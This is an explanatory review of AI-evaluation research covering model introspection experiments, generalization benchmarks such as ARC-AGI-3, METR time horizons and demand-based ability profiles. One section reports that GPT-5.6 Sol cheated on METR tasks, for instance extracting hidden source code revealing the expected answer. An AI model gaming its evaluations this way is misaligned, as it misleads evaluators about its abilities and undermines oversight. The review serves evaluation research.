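Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. These predictions were closer to its eventual choices than the choices it made without reasoning were. The researchers conclude that models have access to their long-term behaviour, but their analysis of Qwen3-32B suggests a more ordinary explanation. Asking for a prediction made that model draw on more of the text at once, which they think led it to read the dilemma more carefully. Careful reading would bring a quick answer closer to a reasoned one even if the model had no access to its future choice.

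### Concept injection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which first appeared in October 2025, tested whether a model's report depends on the state it describes, which comparing predictions doesn't show. The study used *concept injection*, which means changing the state and checking whether the report changes too.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the model's activations. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations at one layer just before the model answered "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words:

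v = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

He then added the vector to the activations while the model worked on an unrelated prompt:

new activations = old activations + α × v

The constant α sets the strength of the injection. Real layers have thousands of activations, but if a layer had only two, and they were (3, 1) for "bread" and (1, 2) on average, v would be (2, −1). An injection with α = 2 would then add (4, −2) to the layer's activations.

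The researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, then name the concept correctly. The order matters because a model injected with a "bread" vector tends to start writing about bread, and could infer from its own words that something was wrong.

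In one trial, the vector came from text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported what seemed to be an injected thought and related it to loudness or shouting. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. This figure is probably slightly high because it comes from the best of many settings. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, although that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

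Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, but among the other Claude models, the more capable ones weren't reliably better at detection. Models trained only to predict text, without later training as assistants, gave so many false alarms that they had no net success. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" gave the best results. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 detected only 9 out of 100.

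Injections might simply push the model towards saying yes, so Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was clearly no. The model didn't say yes more often. He also tried a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention an injected concept, such as bread, without claiming an injection. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections.

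In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called it an accident. When he also injected the concept "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply didn't have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, but when it said it had meant the word, that was false, because Lindsey had chosen it.

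### Reading the state or reading the prompt

In some other experiments, researchers ask a model to report a quantity they have computed from its activations. Singh and colleagues re-examined two of these experiments in May 2026 and found that the models could have obtained the answers from the prompt.

Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave a model short descriptions of actions, such as telling a baby that you hate her. They computed a score from the model's activations for each description and sorted the scores into two classes. After seeing some labelled examples, the model labelled new descriptions better than chance, apparently by reading its own activations.

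One version of the score came from a probe trained to separate ethical violations from acceptable actions. A model could therefore get the labels right by judging the ethics of each action. Singh and colleagues removed this shortcut by shuffling the ethics labels before training the probe. The new score still came from the activations but was unrelated to ethics. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label.

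In another version, which used the main pattern of variation in the activations, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the representations of the input words from before the model had processed them in context. The classifier matched or beat the model's predictions, so the input alone contained enough information to do the task.

The second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), used prompts that contradicted what a model had learned. For example, a prompt might give London as the city where George Auriol worked, when the model had learned that it was Paris. They measured how strongly each city was present across the model's layers, sorted the strengths into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class. Singh and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the two names, without indicating that they conflicted. The table shows accuracy when all three classes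 are equally common, so guessing would score 33%.

| | Llama 3-70B: known answer | Llama 3-70B: prompt's answer | Gemma 3-27B: known answer | Gemma 3-27B: prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicting its own class | 47% | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Classifier that saw only the names | 50% | 54% | 52% | 48% |

The classifiers learned from 450 examples while the models saw only 30, so the comparison doesn't prove that the models relied on the names. But it undermines the original conclusion by showing that a system could get these scores without privileged access. The shuffled labels are weaker evidence, since a model might be able to report meaningful internal states but not an arbitrary combination of activations.

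### Second-order computation

Concept injection avoids this problem because nothing in the prompt reveals whether an injection has taken place. Singh and colleagues accept that it tests privileged access, but they also require *second-order computation* for introspection. The model must have a representation about another of its representations, such as "my normal processing was altered", and its report must come from that second-order representation.

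They argue that accurate reports can't establish that a model represents its own state. Suppose injections make some activations unusually large, and large activations directly raise the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered". The reports would be accurate, but the mechanism would be like a fuse, which blows when the current is too high without containing any description of the current. A model that did represent its own state could produce the same words on the same trials, so counting correct answers can't distinguish the two mechanisms.

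Singh and colleagues suggest three things that would be stronger evidence of second-order computation. The internal signal should respond to many kinds of abnormal processing, and the model should use it for other purposes, such as hedging its answers. Researchers should also be able to separate the signal from its usual trigger, for instance by making activations large without an injection. Singh and colleagues don't offer a direct test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

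### Misleading prompts

Singh and colleagues did test a weaker claim, that the reports track injections rather than anything unusual. Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so a model that detected injections and one that detected anything unusual would give the same answers. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and must relate everything to it, but they didn't alter the activations directly.

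The experiment covered five open-weight models but couldn't include the Claude models Lindsey used, because nobody outside Anthropic has access to their activations. One of the five, Qwen2.5-72B, almost never reported an injection. The other four often reported one when there was only a misleading prompt. Gemma-3-27B did so in 48.5% of trials with a misleading prompt, but it reported an injection in only 10.9% of trials with a real one.

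These mistakes are partly excusable, because the models could answer only "injection" or "nothing", and "injection" is closer to "something is odd". Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, "manipulated prompt". The table shows how Llama-3.1-70B answered in one version of this test.

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
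| Injection | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Misleading prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

The answers weren't random, since the model reported an injected thought more than twice as often after a real injection as after a misleading prompt. But after real injections, it attributed the effect to the prompt almost as often as it reported an injected thought. It also failed to identify more than half of the misleading prompts, even though they were visible to it. With different wording, it performed close to chance and tended to answer "injected thought". Such a report would be weak evidence that anyone had tampered with the model's activations.

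It is unclear how far this applies to Claude. Llama-3.1-70B did best with injections at layer 2, very close to the input, while Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two thirds of the way through, so the two models may not detect injections in the same way. Lindsey also found that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly and, when asked what word they were thinking about, name a concept he had injected over that sentence, so they weren't simply confusing the concept with the text. But he didn't ask them to distinguish an injection from a prompt that pushes them towards a concept, so Claude might still fail the gaslight test.

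Failing that test wouldn't prove that a model lacks introspection. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could monitor its states without identifying what had disturbed them, just as a person can notice feeling dizzy without knowing whether the cause is illness or a drink. Passing wouldn't prove second-order computation either, because a model could learn to recognise the typical effects of an injection.

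### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey's success rate combines detecting an injection and naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two separately, injecting 821 concepts into two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent replies, Qwen detected 54% of injections at its best layer but named no more than 14% correctly at any layer. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 trials without an injection and Llama only 50.

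Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", and the rest also tended to be pleasant words for concrete things. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should instead have been related to it, such as "toast" for "bread".

The correct guesses seem to come from the injection's effect on what the model writes. When Lederman and Mahowald injected only until the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less when the injection was at later layers. Correct guesses also came later in its replies than wrong ones. At one layer they appeared after about 43 words, compared with about 12 for wrong guesses, perhaps because the vector took time to steer the model away from "apple". Lindsey also finds it unsurprising that the model names the concept, since steering a model towards a concept usually makes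 it talk about that concept.

Lederman and Mahowald also used controls that were harder to pass than Lindsey's unrelated questions. At one setting, injections led Qwen to report in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. They attribute the results at those layers to a tendency to say yes to this kind of prompt. At other layers, the detection rate stayed above the rate of yes answers on every control, which they take as evidence of a real but limited ability.

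Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, argue that models can recover some of the content of their internal states. They injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the earlier part of a conversation, then asked the model about the injections. It detected 0.3% of them without further help, and 39.9% when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With the document, the model's answers also gave more information about which of nine concepts had been injected, 1.05 bits instead of 0.61. Perfect identification would give 3.17 bits.

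Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes the model more likely to mention it in whatever it writes afterwards. The model could therefore name the right concept without having recognised it as injected.

### The mechanism behind detection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, examined how Gemma3-27B detects injections. They found a group of internal features, which they call *gates*, that push the model towards answering "No" by default. Earlier in the network, a very large number of "evidence carriers" each respond weakly to particular disturbances. An injection activates some of these carriers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "Yes".

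When Macar and colleagues reset the gates to their normal activity during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed gate activity into runs without an injection, the model reported one up to 25% of the time. The reports therefore depend on gate activity, which can also produce false reports.

An earlier study by Godet had found that injections moved another model, Mistral-22B, towards "yes" even on questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. If injections triggered detection in Gemma only by pushing activations along a single "yes" direction, reversing a vector that triggered detection should stop it from doing so. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23% of pairs, both directions triggered detection, which a single "yes" direction can't explain. Naming the concept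 relied on mechanisms in later layers that were mostly separate from those for detecting it, in agreement with Lederman and Mahowald.

The ability to detect injections seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The version of Gemma without this training reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse responses. Perhaps this training mainly teaches the model to say no by default, and an injection suppresses that response.

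The same default may hide some of what models can detect. Removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single extra vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts outside the training set, with no false alarms. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that even a model with 7 billion parameters can learn to name injected concepts it never saw in training. Singh and colleagues caution that such training may create a mechanism for the task instead of revealing one the model already had. Macar and colleagues think their vector mostly amplifies existing mechanisms, because it left the pattern across layers largely unchanged.

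### Disagreements about data and about words

Some of these researchers disagree less about the results than about what to call them. Lindsey suggested that detection might rest on a mechanism that responds to anomalies, which is close to how Singh and colleagues interpret their own results. He calls an ability "introspective awareness" if the model's report is accurate and depends on the internal state through a route inside the model. The model must also register the fact about its state internally before reporting it, though he acknowledges having only indirect evidence for this. Singh and colleagues reserve "introspection" for a stronger capacity to inspect one's own states, and they don't claim that Lindsey meant this by his term.

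Similarly, the disagreement over self-prediction is about what to call it, which more trials wouldn't settle. Naphade and colleagues count it as "policy introspection". They distinguish this from "mechanistic introspection", which concerns a model's parameters and activations and which they didn't test. Lindsey prefers the term "self-modelling", which Zeng and colleagues use without claiming any inner access.

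Other disagreements are about facts. The results of Binder and colleagues and of Song and colleagues conflict if both are meant to test whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than similar models can predict it. A direct test would compare the model's predictions with those of near-copies given the same records. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues disagree with Lederman and Mahowald about whether a model recognises the content of an injection or is merely more likely to mention it.

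Anthropic could also run the gaslight test on its own models to find out whether Claude can tell an injection from a misleading prompt. Outside researchers could already learn more from Gemma, which both Singh and colleagues and Macar and colleagues studied. If a misleading prompt suppresses the same gates as an injection, the circuit probably detects unusual states in general. If the gates stay active while Gemma wrongly reports an injection, the mistake must have another cause.

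## Testing one system across many similar environments

People usually want to use a robot or an agent in settings where it has not been tested. Researchers therefore treat the possible settings as a family, test the system on a sample of them, and use the results to estimate how well it will do across the family, which is its cross-task proficiency.

Researchers define a family of environments either by writing a program that generates them, such as a simulator that lays out a different warehouse every time it starts, or by building them by hand to a common specification. A generator fixes the family's boundaries exactly and can produce any number of environments. The boundaries of a handmade family are vaguer because they depend on which ideas its designers had and kept.

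In both cases, the test environments have to be new to the system. Otherwise a high score may mostly reflect memorisation, as it did for the robot arms on the LIBERO benchmark.

### Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels are generated by a program that varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. An agent trained on only a handful of fixed levels could overfit, for example by learning to jump at the fortieth step because that is where the pit is. This would not help on a level where the pit is somewhere else.

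*Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) follows the usual procedure, which is to train an agent on the first 200 levels of each game and then test it on levels from the game's full range. The difference between the two scores is the generalization gap:

gap = average score on training levels − average score on new levels

Suppose an agent solves 95% of its training levels and 70% of new ones. The 70% is an estimate of its cross-task proficiency, which a test on the training levels would have overstated by 25 percentage points. A small gap between the two scores doesn't show that an agent is proficient, since an agent that solves 30% of both kinds of level has no gap.

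*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition based on Procgen as the first to focus directly on generalization across a broad set of generated tasks. But the usual procedure tests an agent on new levels of games it has already practised, so it can't measure how well the agent would do at a game outside Procgen's sixteen.

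### What 70 out of 100 means

Suppose the agent solved 70 of 100 unseen levels. The simplest 95% interval for its success rate over the whole family is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.70 ± 0.09

This gives 61% to 79%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 60% to 78%. If researchers repeated the test many times with new levels, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many levels.

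The calculation assumes that the levels are a random sample of the family and that the results are independent. Running the agent ten times on each of ten levels also produces 100 results, but they contain less information. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at repeated attempts by the same AI at the same software task. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if they were independent.

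Near-copies cause the same problem. If the 100 levels are ten variants of each of ten designs, and all the variants of a design succeed or fail together, the agent has in effect passed seven of ten tests, and the Wilson interval is 40% to 89%.

Even if the sample is drawn perfectly, the interval applies only to the family of environments it was drawn from. For the Procgen agent, that means new levels of the same game under the same test conditions.

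### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions in AI reasoning, tests agents on new games instead of new levels of old games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 turn-based puzzle games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. In one game, the player has to get through a maze while dealing with guards and moving patrols. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

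The designers wanted every game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. As a practical check, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games, kept 55 to test companies' models, and reserved another 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so the public games aren't a random sample of the whole set. ARC Prize reports that one competitor found that results on public games didn't reliably predict scores on hidden ones. This is a problem for independent research, because outsiders can test systems only on the public games, as *Schema* (2026) did with all 183 of their levels.

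The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the environments. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level. Some people can therefore solve each game, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48%.

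An agent's score depends on how many actions it uses as well as how many levels it finishes:

level score = (human baseline actions / agent's actions)²

The baseline is roughly the median for people who finished the level. A cap limits the credit for beating it, and later levels count for more. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
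|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 5 |

The agent's score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%, although it finished three of the five levels. The overall score is the average of the scores for all the games, so it isn't the share of games solved.

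At the release in March 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% against a revised human baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the original scores, which compared agents with the second-best of ten people. On that stricter scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Opus scored 0.25%.

Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's record of 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. With 55 games, each scored between 0% and 100%, the margin of error around 62.7% is at most about 13 points, so a lucky selection of games doesn't explain the rise.

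### Does the score belong to the model?

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same hidden games. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, but not its private reasoning. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses the context management that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both at six levels of reasoning effort:

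| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% score is the best of six results with the adapter, but even the worst of them beats every result on the standard harness. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. With maximum effort and the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

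OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

One reason to credit the model with the higher score is that these settings contain no knowledge of the games. Other harnesses do, including one that researchers at Duke University developed while working with three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, would exclude harnesses built for the benchmark but allow general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's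 *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

But Astra scored 62.7% without its usual memory, so the memory clearly contributed to the 99.9%. Both scores measure a combination of model and harness, because discarding private reasoning is also a design choice, and it may handicap some models more than others. The higher score is more relevant to a company that plans to use OpenAI's context management, while a developer whose software discards the reasoning should expect a score closer to the lower one.

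Comparisons between models need the same care. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a provider adapter by December 2026. The winner of the foundation's own competition, a system that can run offline, scored 72.56%. The test can't measure improvement beyond 100%, but a perfect score doesn't prove that the system would solve every game of this kind. A system that fails 5% of such games would still have about a 6% chance of solving 55 in a row.

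### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports proficiency as a length of time instead of a percentage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

The current test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them, with about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times, so it relies on an expert's estimate or similar evidence. An agent then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

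log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time. The constant α is higher for more capable agents, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 0.5, the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, with t in minutes, the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. So a horizon of 128 minutes doesn't mean that the agent can work for that long.

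Someone who needs more reliability can read the same curve at 80%. The left side is then log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, and the horizon in the example drops to about 26 minutes. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be larger for real models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

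The curve also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead and found that difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results better on groups of related tasks not used in the fitting, mostly for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

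METR assembled its tasks by hand, so they are not a random sample of software work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that a computer can score every task in the original set, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. The estimates do seem fairly stable when METR adds similar tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

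### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
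| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know how often the agent will do the job as instructed, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures robust.

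The estimates differ so much because there are very few long tasks. The longest take people about 30 hours, so the estimates of 71 and 270 hours both come from extending the curve beyond the task lengths METR tested. A few results on the longest tasks can greatly shift the point where the curve crosses 50%.

This problem can arise without cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left too few failures to show where its ability ended. METR has warned since May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. Mythos Preview was still the latest model on the chart when Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October.

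### From the average to the next task

If an agent's true success rate over a family of environments is 70%, it will solve an average of seven out of every ten new environments from that family. In about 96% of batches of ten, it will solve between four and nine. An owner can use the average to plan for hundreds of tasks, but may be badly misled by it when there is only one.

For a single task, 70% is a sensible estimate only if nothing else is known about it. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So 50% poorly described its chances on most of these tasks. Better estimates have to use information about the individual task, such as which abilities it requires or the agent's own forecast.

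The interval doesn't apply to tasks outside the family. Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the previous ARC-AGI-3 record, but The Decoder reports a much smaller improvement on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. This would be consistent with training aimed at a particular style of puzzle, though the Witness results can't establish what Anthropic trained the model on.

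Time horizons also vary between fields. METR found similar growth in other domains but very different absolute horizons, and expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The measure may mean little in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite a video-understanding test in which the time a task took humans correlated little with whether AI succeeded.

Even ordinary software work may differ too much from METR's tasks for the results to carry over. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and the human sample is small and biased. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that agents do worse on messier ones. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on real tasks inside AI companies at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Horizons estimated from benchmarks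 were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

Naam's comparison is rough. He adjusted OpenAI's figure himself, and derived the benchmark horizons from a general capability index instead of measuring them. METR's times also come from people new to the project, and he notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even with the full tenfold adjustment, the benchmark horizons would still be three or four times too long.

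An owner with a different kind of work can get more relevant evidence by testing the agent on a random sample of that work. If the agent succeeds on 14 of 20 tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate is wide (48% to 85%), but it applies to the work the owner needs done.

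## Predicting performance on new tasks from ability profiles

An average benchmark score doesn't show which tasks a system will fail. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a forecast based on this score would be the same for a very easy problem as for a very hard one.

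### Item response theory

Psychologists have long made forecasts for individual questions using *item response theory*, which gives each test taker an ability and each question (or item) a difficulty. A common version calculates the chance of a correct answer as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is a slope that sets how sharply success falls as difficulty rises. With an ability of 2, a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 73%. If the difficulty equals the ability, the chance is 50%, and if the difficulty is 3, it is 27%. METR's time horizons come from the same kind of curve, with difficulty measured by the time humans need for a task.

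Researchers can't observe θ or b directly, so they usually estimate both from which test takers answered which items correctly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) notes that these estimates depend on the population of test takers. This rarely matters for people, because one large sample of adults is much like another. It matters more for AI models, because they are more varied and new ones replace them within months.

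Suppose a test contains a long multiplication and a question about an obscure date. Large models that answer without reasoning may do worse on the multiplication, while small reasoning models may do worse on the date. The measured difficulty of each question then depends on which models are in the pool used to estimate it, and so does the measured ability of any model tested on these questions. Zhou and colleagues cite two studies of language models, a few months apart, that found different sets of underlying abilities.

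A new task also has no difficulty score until several systems have attempted it, which is too late for someone deciding whether to give it to an AI system. One solution is to calculate the task's difficulty from its features, a method psychologists developed for test items in the 1970s.

### Rating what each task demands

Zhou and colleagues built on that idea with 18 rubrics that each rate one demand of a task from 0 (none) to 5 or above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes, because both can make a task harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten simple additions marked as a single question take longer than one addition but need no more skill with numbers.

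Tasks at each level are meant to be doable by about a tenth as many people as tasks one level below, though this was a rule of thumb for writing the rubrics, not a measurement. A 19th number, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess would fail, which is 75% for a question with four options.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For example, a question about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get a 4 for understanding minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

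Every later step of the method depends on these ratings, so five of the researchers checked a sample of 900. Three people rated each one, and the group discussed any large disagreements. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. But the index is lenient, since by its standard formula two raters who always differ by exactly one level on a six-level scale would score 0.83. The raters also helped write the paper, and people who don't know what the rubrics are meant to measure might agree less.

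*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026), a later study, reports less encouraging results. It introduced a different set of 18 rubrics, which both GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash applied. The two models' ratings were almost unrelated for two demands, attention and remembering to do something later, with correlations of 0.09 or less. Correlations for the other 16 ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. Language models can evidently rate some demands consistently but not others, so each new rubric needs its own check.

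### From ratings to abilities

To profile a system, Zhou and colleagues run it on the rated questions. For each demand, they plot the system's success rate against the demand's level and fit a logistic curve. Its ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences, so it should succeed on about half the questions at that level, a larger share at lower levels and a smaller share at higher levels. The 18 demands give a profile of 18 abilities, which can be computed without results from any other system.

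An ability should also depend less than an average score on which questions are chosen. Llama answered 62% of the questions used for its natural science curve correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that average to below 40%, but would not change the success rate at each level or the ability of 4.3. The sensitivity of averages to the choice of questions may explain some of the conflicting claims about whether language models can reason. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, whose researchers co-led the work, reports that the same model can score above 90% on undemanding reasoning tests and below 15% on demanding ones.

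Most questions make several demands at once, so a failure is hard to attribute to any one of them. For each curve, Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only the questions on which no other demand was rated higher than the one being plotted, which left 3,785 questions for natural sciences. Other demands can still be rated equally high. For example, a chemistry question rated 4 for both science and logic stays in the set, and a model that fails it for lack of logic will look worse at chemistry.

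Ability estimates at the top of the scale are also uncertain because few questions were at level 5. When fitting each curve, the researchers added an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight. Estimates above 5 therefore depend heavily on this artificial point.

The profiles of the 15 models followed a plausible pattern. Larger models had more knowledge, while reasoning models were better at logic, quantitative problems and picking out relevant information. Reasoning models also seemed better at understanding minds, but only about 300 questions tested this.

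### Predicting success on a new task

One way to predict whether a system will succeed at a task is to compare its abilities with the task's demands. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4. Zhou and colleagues consider this method less powerful than training an *assessor*, a separate program that predicts whether a particular system will succeed.

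Zhou and colleagues' assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It takes a question's 18 demand ratings and unguessability score, and learns from the system's graded answers which combinations lead to failure. They compared it with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a Llama model they trained to predict success from the question's text.

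They tested all three on new questions from tasks used in training, on tasks left out of training, and on whole benchmarks left out of training. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| | Demand ratings | Word summary | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC: new questions | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
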